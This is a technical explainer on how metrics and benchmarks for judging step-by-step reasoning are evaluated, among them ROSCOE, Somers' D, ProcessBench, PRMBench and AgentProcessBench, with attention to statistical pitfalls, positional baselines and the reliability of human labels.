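A perturbed chain is a correct chain with a deliberately inserted error. Golovneva and colleagues made such chains by altering half of the solutions in six datasets. They had twelve rules for inserting errors, eleven of which they used on MATH. The twelfth replaces a named entity. Eight of the rules work on any text, and the other four change numbers or operators in arithmetic. In the egg problem, replacing one number could turn "16 - 7 = 9" into "16 - 5 = 9" and leave every other line unchanged.

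The datasets range from 1,840 examples (EntailmentBank) to 272,430 (ProofWriter), with 2,305 in ASDiv, 9,060 in EQASC, 12,500 in MATH and 97,975 in AQuA. These totals include the portions used to train the embedding model, but the team tested the metrics only on the test portions. Nobody has to read the perturbed chains to label them, because the program that inserts an error also records its type.

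### Chains that people marked

The second kind of data is slower to produce. Golovneva and colleagues collected 965 model-written chains for five datasets. Two of these, GSM8K and e-SNLI, also appeared in the comparison with references. DROP contains questions about a paragraph that require counting or arithmetic, and CosmosQA and SemEval contain commonsense questions about everyday stories. GPT-3 wrote all the chains except those for GSM8K, which came from earlier work.

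The five expert annotators rated each chain from 1 to 5 for overall quality and for coherence, and answered yes-or-no questions about errors. Each chain took them about two and a half minutes. The team had first tried anonymous crowd workers but found it hard to get accurate labels from them, even when paying more than $30 an hour. In describing the annotation, the team does not report how often the experts agreed.

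The table shows how many chains contained each type of error.

| Error | DROP (210 chains) | GSM8K (200) | e-SNLI (151) | CosmosQA (195) | SemEval (209) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 109 | 81 | 40 | 99 | 67 |
| Factuality | 19 | 56 | 15 | 44 | 31 |
| Coherency | 20 | 57 | 17 | 48 | 17 |
| Redundancy | 25 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 19 |
| Commonsense | 3 | 58 | 5 | 18 | 1 |
| Grammar | 8 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 6 |
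| Hallucination | 4 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| Arithmetic | 2 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Repetition | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Missing steps are the most common fault, with 396 cases in the 965 chains, while repetition occurs in only ten. The models date from 2022 or earlier, so the proportions may be quite different for current ones, but the small counts affect every result from these data.

### Somers' D

Somers' D measures how well a score separates two groups. To compute it, take every possible pair of one sound chain and one faulty chain, and check which of the two has the higher score:

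D = (pairs in which the sound chain scores higher - pairs in which the faulty chain scores higher) / all such pairs

Suppose three sound chains score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two faulty chains score 0.7 and 0.3. Pairing each sound chain with each faulty chain gives six pairs. The sound chain scores higher in five pairs and lower in one (0.6 against 0.7), so D = (5 - 1) / 6 = 0.67. A tied pair adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator. D is near 0 when scores are unrelated to errors, and negative when faulty chains tend to score higher.

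Many papers instead report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sound chain outscores a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. It is related to D by D = 2 × AUROC - 1. In the example, AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83, which is higher than the D of 0.67 but represents the same result.

Golovneva and colleagues preferred Somers' D to the more common Kendall's tau because labels with only two values produce many ties. The five chains in the example form ten pairs, and in four of them both chains have the same label. Kendall's tau-b corrects for ties only in part, so it would reach at most 0.77 here, even if every sound chain outscored every faulty one.

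Somers' D depends only on the order of the scores, so a high value does not guarantee that one threshold will work across datasets. For one ROSCOE score, a threshold of about 0.95 separated chains with a repeated step from intact ones on EntailmentBank. On EQASC, the same threshold would have rejected nearly all the chains, including the intact ones. Golovneva and colleagues found that thresholds for the baseline metrics also varied between datasets. Anyone who wants to accept or reject individual chains needs some labelled examples from their own data to set the threshold.

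### Reporting the best of many scores

A score that has nothing to do with errors will still have a D somewhat above or below zero by chance. With m sound chains, n faulty chains and no ties, the standard error of D for such a score is

√((m + n + 1) / (3 × m × n))

For 100 sound and 100 faulty chains, the standard error of D for a useless score is √(201 / 30,000), or about 0.08. The highest of 18 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.82 standard errors above the mean, so if someone tests 18 independent useless scores and reports only the highest D, it will average about 0.15.

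| Chains | Standard error of D | Average best of 18 useless scores |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sound, 100 faulty | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 190 sound, 10 faulty | 0.19 | 0.34 |

Both rows have 200 chains in total, but the estimate in the second row is less precise because precision depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Many groups in the human-judged data are even smaller. Only 7 of the 200 GSM8K chains contain an arithmetic error. With only 2 repetitions among the 210 DROP chains, the standard error is about 0.41.

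The ROSCOE paper has 18 scores, which its summary tables group into four families. The tables report each family's highest correlation across all error types. Golovneva and colleagues first drop any correlation that is not significant at the 5% level, but useless scores can still pass by chance. Each has a 2.5% chance of passing in the favourable direction, so among 18 independent useless scores, the chance that at least one passes is 37%. With 10 faulty chains, a score needs a D of about 0.37 to pass, so any useless score that passes will look impressive.

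The procedure also gives some metrics more chances than others. One family has four reference-free scores, so it has 36 combinations with the nine error types, while ROUGE-L has nine combinations.

Luck can't explain all of the ROSCOE results. The scores measure overlapping things, so they count as fewer than 18 independent attempts, and a correlation of 0.5 on the 81 GSM8K chains with missing steps would be six standard errors from zero. High values are doubtful when they might come from only a few chains. On DROP, for example, one family reaches 0.82, but the summary table does not name the error type, so readers have to check the detailed results to learn whether that figure comes from 109 chains or 2.

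The usual remedy is to choose the best score on one half of the data and report its result on the other half. Researchers can also commit to their comparisons in advance, as Yeadon and colleagues did for one of their experiments. They had 237 solutions from three models that each answered the same 79 questions, and solutions to the same question tend to be easy or hard together. They therefore resampled whole questions to estimate the uncertainty. Treating the solutions as 237 independent observations would have made the results look more precise than they were.

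### ProcessBench

Somers' D measures whether a metric detects that a chain is faulty, but not whether it locates the error. ProcessBench tests both. A model receives a problem and a solution in numbered steps, and must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or -1 if there is none. Steps are numbered from 0, so the correct output for the egg problem is 1 for Chain A, -1 for Chain B and 0 for Chain C. A model that returns the number of Chain A's last step gets no credit.

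The benchmark has 3,400 solutions by twelve models, 400 to GSM8K problems and 1,000 to problems from each of the three harder sets. The annotators had to pass an examination and complete a tutorial. Many still hesitated over problems they were not sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions but told them to check the model's steps one by one.

Three annotators first labelled each solution independently. If they disagreed, a fourth and, if needed, a fifth joined until three gave the same label. The team discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed. Among the remaining solutions, the first three annotators had all agreed on 95.9% of the sound GSM8K solutions, but on only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones.

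Zheng and colleagues compute two accuracies. One is the share of faulty solutions for which the model names exactly the right step, and the other is the share of sound solutions that it passes. The final score, which they call F1, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty) × (accuracy on sound) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on sound)

This differs from the F1 of ROUGE and BERTScore, which combines precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a model can't get a good score by passing or rejecting everything. Three results on the GSM8K problems show the effect.

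| Model | Accuracy on faulty | Accuracy on sound | Plain average | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 88.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.5 | 100.0 | 57.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4 | 6.2 | 25.3 | 10.9 |

The formula also helps check figures that one paper has copied from another. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) lists Llama-3.3-70B's accuracies on the MATH problems as 43.3 and 83.2, with an F1 of 59.4, but those accuracies would give an F1 of 57.0. In the original ProcessBench results, the second accuracy is 94.6, which gives 59.4.

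Some metrics score each step and need a threshold to separate wrong steps from correct ones. Zheng and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the GSM8K problems and kept it for the other three sets. When they instead chose the best threshold for each set, one model's F1 on OlympiadBench rose from 22.9 to 27.1. The higher figure is an upper bound, because in practice nobody can tune a threshold on the test answers.

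F1 does not distinguish faulty solutions with wrong final answers from those with right ones. Of the 759 faulty Omni-MATH solutions, 500 have wrong answers, and a model can flag these just by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. Yeadon and colleagues report the two groups separately, which shows a difference that an overall figure would have hidden. When they told eight judge models the correct answer, the models flagged many more of the faulty solutions with wrong answers but showed no sign of improvement on those with right answers.

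### PRMBench

*PRMBench* (2025) sorts its test cases into nine classes in three domains, whereas ProcessBench does not record what kind of error a step contains. According to *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), PRMBench has 6,216 problems with 83,456 step labels, and people checked a subset of the data.

| Domain | Class | Roughly what it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Unnecessary steps |
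| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Steps that assume what they are meant to show |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | Claims that conflict with established facts |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Steps that contradict each other |
| Soundness | Domain consistency | Rules applied where they do not hold |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | Confidence that the reasoning does not justify |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | Missing conditions |
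| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | Errors that look plausible |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | Different solutions to the same problem |

Scores for each class can show that a metric is good at finding contradictions but poor at finding missing conditions, which a single F1 can't. Some classes are less informative than others. In the results Zhang and colleagues collected, every model but one scores above 90 on multi-solution consistency, and many score above 99, so this class raises the average for the sensitivity domain but helps little to distinguish the models.

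PRMBench counts a redundant step as an error, though it notes that redundancy doesn't affect correctness. On ProcessBench, a metric that rejected redundant steps would score lower for flagging sound solutions. A metric can therefore do well on one benchmark and badly on the other because the two define a good step differently.

### AgentProcessBench

Both of those benchmarks cover only mathematics. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) provides a similar test for agents, which are models that use tools such as web search or a booking system to carry out tasks. It contains 1,000 trajectories, the records of what an agent wrote and did, with 8,509 agent steps in total. The trajectories come from five models working on the same 200 tasks, which involve answering questions by search, calling software functions and serving simulated customers.

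Annotators give each step one of three labels. A correct step that advances the task gets +1, and an incorrect or harmful one gets -1. A reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable, gets 0. Agents often have to explore, and with only two labels annotators would have to count such a step as either progress or a mistake.

Under the benchmark's error-propagation rule, annotators label every step that depends on an earlier error as -1 until the agent corrects the error or turns to something unrelated. Applied to the egg problem, this rule would give the steps of Chain A the labels +1, -1 and -1.

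Fan and colleagues use two measures. StepAcc is the share of steps for which the model's label matches the human one. FirstErrAcc is the share of trajectories for which the model and the annotators mark the same first error or both mark none. StepAcc gives more weight to long trajectories, and under the propagation rule one early mistake can determine the labels of many later steps. FirstErrAcc counts each trajectory once. For nearly all of the 20 models in the study, FirstErrAcc was lower on average than StepAcc.

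Two experts labelled each trajectory and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767. Kappa is (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement), so the experts would have agreed on about 53% of the steps by chance.

The experts could see labels suggested by three language models while they worked, which might have influenced them. To check this, Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the trajectories without the suggestions. This group agreed with the original labels on 84.1% of steps. The team concluded that the suggestions had mostly made the work easier rather than biased it. The result rules out a very large effect, but the five-point gap could come partly from the suggestions and partly from the new group being different people.

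### Inserted errors can be too easy

Yeadon and colleagues warn that inserted flaws may not resemble the errors that models make. In the egg problem, for example, if a program changes the 9 in "16 - 7 = 9 eggs left" to 8 but leaves the next line as "9 * 2 = 18", the two lines no longer agree, and a metric can detect the mismatch without checking the subtraction. In Chain A, the model carried its wrong 8 into the next line, so a metric can find the error only by doing the subtraction. Similarly, an inserted "hallucination" is a step from another problem, which may be about trains or marbles, while a step that a model invents is more likely to be about eggs.

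The ROSCOE results fit this explanation. The best reference-free ROSCOE correlations range from 0.79 to 1.00 on the perturbed datasets and from 0.54 to 0.82 on the human-judged ones. The two groups of datasets contain different problems, so the type of error may not explain the whole difference.

Inserted errors also occur in different proportions from the errors that models make. The perfect correlation on EQASC comes from scores that detect repeated steps, which the annotators found in about 1% of model-written chains. They found missing steps in 41%, and the reference-free ROSCOE scores do not detect those reliably. A summary that reports only the best result across error types can therefore hide a failure on the most common type.

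### Errors that can be guessed from their position

A model can sometimes find the faulty step in an agent's run without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) examined benchmarks in which a model has to name that step. In three sets of failed runs by customer-service agents, a rule that always names the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time. None of the methods they tested on these sets did as well.

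This happened because most of these agents failed by giving up. No single action had ruined the task, so by convention the label went to the point where the agent stopped. Naagarajan and Streif replayed the runs to look for an action after which success was no longer possible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In a subset of 38 failures with such an action, the best positional rule was right 44% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random guessing.

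They recommend reporting how far a method exceeds the best rule that uses position alone:

positional lift = accuracy of the method - accuracy of the best positional rule

They consider three rules that always pick the first, the middle and the last step, respectively. Choosing the best rule and measuring its accuracy on the same runs would tend to overstate that accuracy, so they choose the rule on a random half of the runs and measure its accuracy on the other half, averaging over many random splits.

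The three rules do much worse on ProcessBench. They are right for 16% to 23% of its faulty solutions, close to the 14% to 21% expected from random guessing. But errors tend to come early, and a rule that always names the same well-chosen step, usually the second, is right for 22% to 28%. A method that locates 30% of the errors therefore beats that rule by only 2 to 8 percentage points.

The F1 score offers some protection, because a rule that reports an error in every solution misjudges all the sound ones and scores zero. But given the accuracies above, a program that flags two-thirds of solutions at random, always at the second step, would get an F1 of about 24 on the GSM8K problems and 21.5 on Omni-MATH. Four of the five existing process reward models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored below 21.5 on Omni-MATH.

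Always predicting the most common label can inflate a score as easily as always predicting the most common position. Based on the proportions that Fan and colleagues publish, labelling every step in AgentProcessBench +1 would give a StepAcc of about 63%, which is higher than eight of the eleven open-weight models in their study scored. A results table is much easier to interpret when it includes a row for such a rule.

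### Overlap between training and test data

If a metric uses a trained model, that model may have seen the test data during training. PRMBench was built from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of about 800,000 human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. Many developers use PRM800K to train models that score steps, so *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves all models trained on it out of its PRMBench comparison. Zhang and colleagues include such models in their table. Two of them have low scores (52.0 and 58.3), but the two with the highest scores (73.9 and 74.6) are the team's own, and the last stage of their training used hard examples from PRM800K. The smaller one had already scored 72.9 before that stage, so the overlap probably explains little of its lead. Zheng and colleagues removed every problem that also appears in ProcessBench before training their own model on PRM800K.

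Even when the training and test data share no problems, a model can learn the kind of error in the test. Golovneva and colleagues trained their embedding model on solutions altered by the same rules as the test chains. On ASDiv, the best correlation in one family of scores was 0.88 with the trained embeddings, compared with 0.20 and 0.52 with two off-the-shelf models. On the GSM8K chains that people had marked, the same family did no better with the trained embeddings (0.39) than with the off-the-shelf ones (0.50 and 0.39).

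The GPRM results may show something similar. Zhang and colleagues trained their models partly on solutions with inserted errors. Their 4-billion-parameter model beats GenPRM-7B, an earlier model, by 6.5 points on PRMBench, which uses synthetic errors. On ProcessBench, which uses natural errors, both models have an average F1 of 74.3. Other differences between the benchmarks could also explain why the lead disappears. Still, a metric's results on natural errors of a kind it wasn't trained on better predict how it will perform in use.

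### Unreliable labels

All these measures treat the human labels as correct. In a pilot study, Yeadon and colleagues had six annotators independently label 18 solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right and 86% on whether the solution contained an error. They named the same first wrong step only 43% of the time, or 64% allowing a difference of one step. Annotators also rated coherence, but they gave the same rating in 92% of cases, so the team dropped it from the main study.

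In the main study, when the physicists and the language models both named a wrong step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. With labels like these, a metric that matched one expert's choice of step 60% of the time would do better than a second expert, and some of its remaining "mistakes" would be cases where the label was wrong.

Even the final answers given as references can be unreliable. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 questions and found that 16 had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. They corrected these answers before testing the judge models.

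Requiring several annotators to agree, as ProcessBench does, produces cleaner labels but excludes the solutions they disagree on. Those solutions are probably among the hardest to judge, so a metric's score on the rest may overstate how well it would do on all of a model's solutions. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this bias and warn that some of the remaining labels may be wrong, particularly for the olympiad problems.

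## The ROSCOE scores

In December 2022, Golovneva and colleagues at Meta published ROSCOE, a set of 18 scores, most of which target a particular kind of fault in a reasoning chain. ROSCOE computes the scores using four kinds of small neural network: an embedding model, an entailment model, a grammar classifier and the language model GPT-2 Large. Each score nominally runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and ROSCOE does not combine them into a total.

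Eleven of the scores need only the source and the chain. The other seven also need a reference chain, which many datasets lack. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) applies ROSCOE to problems from four datasets and notes that only two, e-SNLI and GSM8K, supply reference chains.

In the table, a(x, Y) is the alignment of a sentence x with a text Y, based on the sentence in Y most similar to x. "Step" refers to a step in the chain being scored.

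| Family | Score | Inputs | Calculation | Needs a reference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | Faithfulness-Step | chain, source | mean of a(step, source) | no |
| Semantic alignment | Faithfulness-Token | chain, source | the same mean, taken over all steps and all tokens | no |
| Semantic alignment | Informativeness-Step | chain, source | average of mean a(step, source) and mean a(source sentence, chain) | no |
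| Semantic alignment | Repetition-Token | chain | 1 - highest average token alignment between a step and an earlier one | no |
| Semantic alignment | Hallucination | chain, source, reference | 1 - highest value of (1 - a(step, source)) × (1 - a(step, reference)) | yes |
| Semantic alignment | Redundancy | chain, reference | lowest a(step, reference) | yes |
| Semantic alignment | Semantic Coverage-Step | chain, source, reference | difference between mean a(reference step, source) and mean a(step, source) | yes |
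| Semantic alignment | Reasoning Alignment | chain, reference | mean of a(step, reference) | yes |
| Semantic alignment | Commonsense | chain, source, reference | 1 - highest value of (1 - a(reference step, chain)) × (1 - a(reference step, source)) | yes |
| Semantic alignment | Missing Step | chain, reference | lowest a(reference step, chain) | yes |
| Semantic similarity | Informativeness-Chain | chain, source | (1 + cosine of whole chain and whole source) / 2 | no |
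| Semantic similarity | Repetition-Step | chain | (1 - highest cosine between two steps) / 2 | no |
| Semantic similarity | Semantic Coverage-Chain | chain, reference | (1 + cosine of whole chain and whole reference) / 2 | yes |
| Logical inference | Self-Consistency | chain | 1 - highest probability that two steps contradict each other | no |
| Logical inference | Source-Consistency | chain, source | 1 - highest probability that a step contradicts a source sentence | no |
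| Language coherence | Perplexity-Chain | chain | 1 / perplexity of the whole chain | no |
| Language coherence | Perplexity-Step | chain | 1 / mean perplexity of the separate steps | no |
| Language coherence | Grammar | chain | mean probability that a step is grammatical | no |

### Semantic alignment

The alignment of a step with the source is

a(step, source) = (1 + highest cosine between the step and any source sentence) / 2

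Suppose a chain has three steps whose highest cosine similarities with any source sentence are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.40. The alignments are then 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70. Faithfulness-Step is their mean, (0.90 + 0.95 + 0.70) / 3 = 0.85.

Informativeness-Step also matches each source sentence to its closest step, to measure how much of the source appears in the chain. If the three sentences of the egg problem had alignments of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.55, their mean would be 0.80, and Informativeness-Step would be (0.85 + 0.80) / 2 = 0.825. Despite its name, this score measures coverage of the source, not whether a step adds anything new.

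Faithfulness-Token adds the alignment of every token to the same average. In a chain with three steps and 30 tokens, only 3 of the 33 terms are alignments of whole steps, so the result depends almost entirely on individual tokens.

The six reference-based scores in this family also use alignments. A step lowers the Hallucination score much only if it is far from both the source and the reference. A step whose alignment is 0.70 with the source and 0.60 with the reference gives 1 - (0.30 × 0.40) = 0.88. Golovneva and colleagues multiply the two distances so that the score does not fall when a chain uses relevant general knowledge that is missing from the source.

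In practice, these scores fall in only part of the scale. An alignment below 0.5 requires a negative cosine, which is unusual for two sentences about the same problem. Faithfulness-Step ran from about 0.5 to 1.0 on ProofWriter and from 0.60 to 0.81 on the GSM8K chains, so 0.6 is a very low score.

### Semantic similarity

The three scores in this family compare whole steps or whole texts. Informativeness-Chain embeds the entire source and the entire chain separately, then rescales the cosine similarity of the two embeddings to between 0 and 1.

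Repetition-Step depends on the two most similar steps in a chain. If the cosines between a chain's three pairs of steps are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90, the score is (1 - 0.90) / 2 = 0.05. If one step exactly copies another, the score is 0. Two unrelated steps have a cosine of about 0, which gives a score of about 0.5, so even a chain with no repetition scores well below 1.

Correct arithmetic often uses repetitive wording. In one GSM8K chain about potted plants, nearly every step has the form "she has so many, for a total of so many". Golovneva and colleagues found no error in the chain, but its Repetition-Step score was 0.001, about as low as the scores of chains that actually repeat steps.

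### Logical inference

Self-Consistency is 1 minus the highest probability of contradiction that an entailment model assigns to any pair of steps. Suppose a chain about the eggs contains the steps "She sells all the remaining eggs" and "She keeps 2 of the remaining eggs", and the model assigns this pair a probability of 0.70. If the other pairs have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, Self-Consistency is 1 - 0.70 = 0.30. Source-Consistency applies the same formula to pairs of one step and one source sentence.

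Golovneva and colleagues take the worst pair because a contradiction anywhere undermines the whole argument. But longer chains have more chances for a false alarm, since three steps form 3 pairs and ten steps form 45. If the entailment model wrongly flagged 2% of harmless pairs, independently of each other, it would flag about 6% of sound three-step chains and 60% of sound ten-step chains. Repetition-Step has the same weakness.

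### Language coherence

Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict:

perplexity = exp(-(1/n) × the sum over the n tokens of log p(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means that GPT-2's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. ROSCOE takes the reciprocal, so the score is 1/20 = 0.05. In Perplexity-Chain, GPT-2's context includes all the earlier steps, while in Perplexity-Step it includes only the earlier part of the current step.

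Perplexity-Chain is higher for text that is more predictable to GPT-2, even if the reasoning is bad. GPT-2 can easily predict a step that it has just processed, so repeating a step tends to raise the score. Golovneva and colleagues inserted repeated steps in five datasets, and the correlations were negative in all five, from -0.17 to -0.69. A negative correlation means that the faulty chains tended to score higher than the sound ones. On the GSM8K chains that people had marked for errors, the correlations were negative for all nine types of error, including -0.41 for the 81 chains with missing steps.

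The grammar classifier gave a high score, 0.982, to a solution that was missing the verb "find". But Golovneva and colleagues report that it gives low scores to some very simple chains and to sentences that merely sound unnatural.

### Tuning the embedding model

The alignment and similarity scores depend on the embedding model. Golovneva and colleagues tested two off-the-shelf models, all-mpnet-base-v2 and a version of SimCSE, and then tuned SimCSE further on reasoning problems. According to the tuned model's Hugging Face download page, *roscoe 512 roberta base*, the training data were the six datasets the team also used for its tests with inserted errors, plus StrategyQA, a set of questions with implicit reasoning steps.

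Each training example has three parts: a problem s, its reference chain r and an altered copy h of that chain. Training moves the embedding of s towards r and away from h. SimCSE's standard loss for problem i is

loss = -log [exp(cos(sᵢ, rᵢ)/0.05) / the sum over j of (exp(cos(sᵢ, rⱼ)/0.05) + exp(cos(sᵢ, hⱼ)/0.05))]

where j runs over the 64 problems in the batch. The small divisor makes the loss sensitive to slight differences. Leaving the other 63 problems aside, cosines of 0.90 with the correct chain and 0.88 with the altered one give the correct chain only 60% of the total, for a loss of 0.51. If training pushes the altered chain down to 0.70, the correct chain's share rises to 98% and the loss falls to 0.02.

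The team drew 500,000 examples from each dataset, with replacement. ASDiv has only 2,305 problems, so each of its training problems came up more than 200 times on average. They trained the model for five epochs and kept the version that best separated correct chains from altered ones on validation data.

"Reference-free" therefore describes only the scoring, since the tuned model has already learned from many reference chains. It has also learned what the team's own alterations look like. The effect is clearest for Informativeness-Chain. The next table gives its Somers' D on inserted errors and on natural ones.

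| Data and error | all-mpnet-base-v2 | SimCSE, untuned | SimCSE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, step negated | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| MATH, one number changed | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| MATH, one operator changed | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| MATH, all steps shuffled | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K, natural factual errors | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| GSM8K, natural coherency errors | 0.00 | -0.01 | 0.10 |
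| GSM8K, overall quality | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Shuffling the steps of a solution does not change its topic, yet tuning lowered the cosine similarity between shuffled chains and their problems. The cosine now reflects both similarity of meaning and whether a chain looks like one the team had altered. It almost lost its ability to detect flawed chains on GSM8K, where the errors came from a language model. GSM8K was not part of the tuning data, so unfamiliar problems, as well as unfamiliar errors, may explain some of the loss.

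### Results on inserted errors

In the main comparison, Golovneva and colleagues gave the older measures the same inputs as ROSCOE, so ROUGE, BERTScore and the others compared each chain with the source instead of a reference, a task they were not designed for. The baselines also included PRISM, which uses a paraphrasing model, and CTC, which estimates how much of one text's information appears in another.

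Each result below is the highest that any score in the group reached on any type of inserted error.

| Dataset | Best ROSCOE result | Score and error | Best baseline result | Baseline and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | 0.955 | Informativeness-Chain, negated step | 0.453 | PRISM, unrelated step |
| MATH | 0.949 | Repetition-Step, repeated step | 0.282 | CTC-Consistency, grammar error |
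| AQuA | 0.991 | Repetition-Step, repeated step | 0.317 | BARTScore, removed step |
| ProofWriter | 0.788 | Grammar, grammar error | 0.513 | CTC-Consistency, unrelated step |
| EQASC | 1.000 | Repetition-Step, repeated step | 0.485 | CTC-Relevancy, removed step |
| ASDiv | 0.879 | Faithfulness-Step, shuffled operators | 0.396 | CTC-Consistency, changed number |

ROSCOE is far ahead of the baselines in every row, but three of its six results are for repeated steps. The inserted repetitions are exact copies, so a program could find them by looking for identical lines, without a neural network. The baselines were unlikely to detect this error because comparing a chain with the source does not show that a step occurs twice.

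A score that detects one type of error well can fail badly on another. On EQASC, Repetition-Step has a correlation of 1.000 for repeated steps and -1.000 for removed ones. This is probably because EQASC's reference chains are very short, so removing a step leaves nothing to compare and the score takes its best value.

Without a reference solution, the ROSCOE scores are weakest at detecting removed steps. Their best results range from 0.18 to 0.44. On AQuA, ProofWriter and EQASC, one of the baselines did better than all eleven reference-free scores.

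Golovneva and colleagues also inserted one, two or three errors into the same solution to see whether the scores fell as the number of errors increased. The alignment and similarity scores responded consistently on both MATH and EntailmentBank. On MATH, the language coherence scores and the baselines hardly responded.

### Results on model-written chains

The next table gives the equivalent maximum for the chains that experts marked, with the number of chains containing each error in brackets.

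| Dataset | Best ROSCOE result | Score and error | ROUGE-L | Best baseline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 0.824 | Repetition-Step, redundancy (25) | 0.278 | 0.462 |
| GSM8K | 0.638 | Repetition-Step, redundancy (13) | 0.252 | 0.256 |
| e-SNLI | 0.799 | Repetition-Token, hallucination (4) | 0.557 | 0.647 |
| CosmosQA | 0.658 | Repetition-Step, redundancy (15) | -0.441 | 0.275 |
| SemEval | 0.535 | Repetition-Step, redundancy (19) | -0.478 | none above zero |

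All five of ROSCOE's best results come from its repetition scores, and four of the five are for redundancy. These results show that the suite can detect padding, but are weak evidence that it detects bad reasoning.

The two GSM8K figures most likely to be quoted together, ROSCOE's 0.638 and ROUGE-L's 0.252, are for different errors. ROSCOE's figure is for the 13 redundant chains, on which ROUGE-L scored 0.054. ROUGE-L's figure is for the 81 chains with missing steps, on which ROSCOE's Repetition-Step, with the same untuned embeddings, scored 0.354. ROSCOE's lead on missing steps, the more common error, is therefore about 0.10, much smaller than the 0.39 difference between the quoted figures. For overall quality, ROSCOE scored 0.322 and ROUGE-L scored 0.176.

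Some of the baselines' negative correlations are as informative as ROSCOE's positive ones. BARTScore had a correlation of -0.835 with redundancy on DROP, because a chain that copies the passage is easy to predict from the passage. Anyone who noticed this on a few labelled examples could reverse the score's sign and detect redundancy slightly better than with ROSCOE's best score.

A more direct test is to compare each score with the kind of error that it is supposed to find.

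| Score | Target error | DROP | GSM8K | e-SNLI | CosmosQA | SemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness-Step (tuned) | factuality | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Source-Consistency | factuality | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Self-Consistency | coherency | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.19 | -0.09 |
| Repetition-Step (untuned SimCSE) | redundancy | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

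Repetition-Step is the only ROSCOE score that works well on all five datasets. Source-Consistency has weaker correlations, but they are positive on all five, and it finds factual errors more reliably than Faithfulness-Step. Faithfulness-Step does well on DROP, where a reasoning chain mostly has to restate facts from a passage, but it has no relation to factual errors on GSM8K, where the chain has to calculate.

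### Why closeness to the source is a poor test

A reasoning chain is supposed to reach a conclusion that the source does not already contain, but the alignment scores favor steps that repeat the source. In the example with alignments of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.70, suppose the 0.70 step works out the owner's earnings. Replacing it with "Hens lay 16 eggs a day", copied from the problem, would raise the step's alignment to 1.00 and Faithfulness-Step from 0.85 to 0.95, even though the chain would no longer answer the question.

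Golovneva and colleagues give several real examples of this. One ProofWriter chain reads "Gary is red. All red things are nice. Gary is nice." The first two sentences come from the source, and the third follows from them. Because the conclusion is new, it lowers the average, and the chain gets 0.740, the lowest score of any unaltered chain in that set. In DROP, a chain that copied most of a passage about Peter the Great's campaigns got 0.966 on Informativeness-Step, although the annotators marked it redundant. Across the 25 redundant DROP chains, correlations for Faithfulness-Step ranged from -0.57 to -0.64, depending on the embedding model.

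Short answers also score poorly. A SemEval story describes wrapping a tie for Father's Day, and the question is whether the present was for Christmas. The correct chain, "The answer is incorrect, because it was Father's Day", scored 0.635. A chain about someone cooking an omelette scored 0.776, even though it mentioned a nurse who does not appear in the story.

Arithmetic errors are even harder to detect. "16 - 7 = 8" and "16 - 7 = 9" differ by only one token, so their embeddings are close. Even a perfect measure of similarity to the source would have no basis for scoring the 9 higher, because neither 8 nor 9 appears in the egg problem. With the two untuned models, the correlation between Faithfulness-Step and changed numbers in MATH was 0.06 and 0.07.

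Misreadings of the problem can go undetected for the same reason. In one GSM8K problem, Rory orders two sandwiches at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1.00 each, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. The reasoning chain includes only one of each item and arrives at $17 instead of $29. It uses the prices, fee and tip from the problem, and its Faithfulness-Token score of 0.801 was among the highest in the set.

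The tuned embeddings do better on some errors, but partly because they detect miscopied sentences. In an EntailmentBank chain about the phases of the moon, the altered step is a negated copy of a source sentence, and Informativeness-Chain drops to 0.542. In a chain about hunting, the alteration negates the conclusion, so that an animal whose population falls to zero is not extinct, but the chain still scores 0.983. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the conclusion does not overlap in wording with the source.

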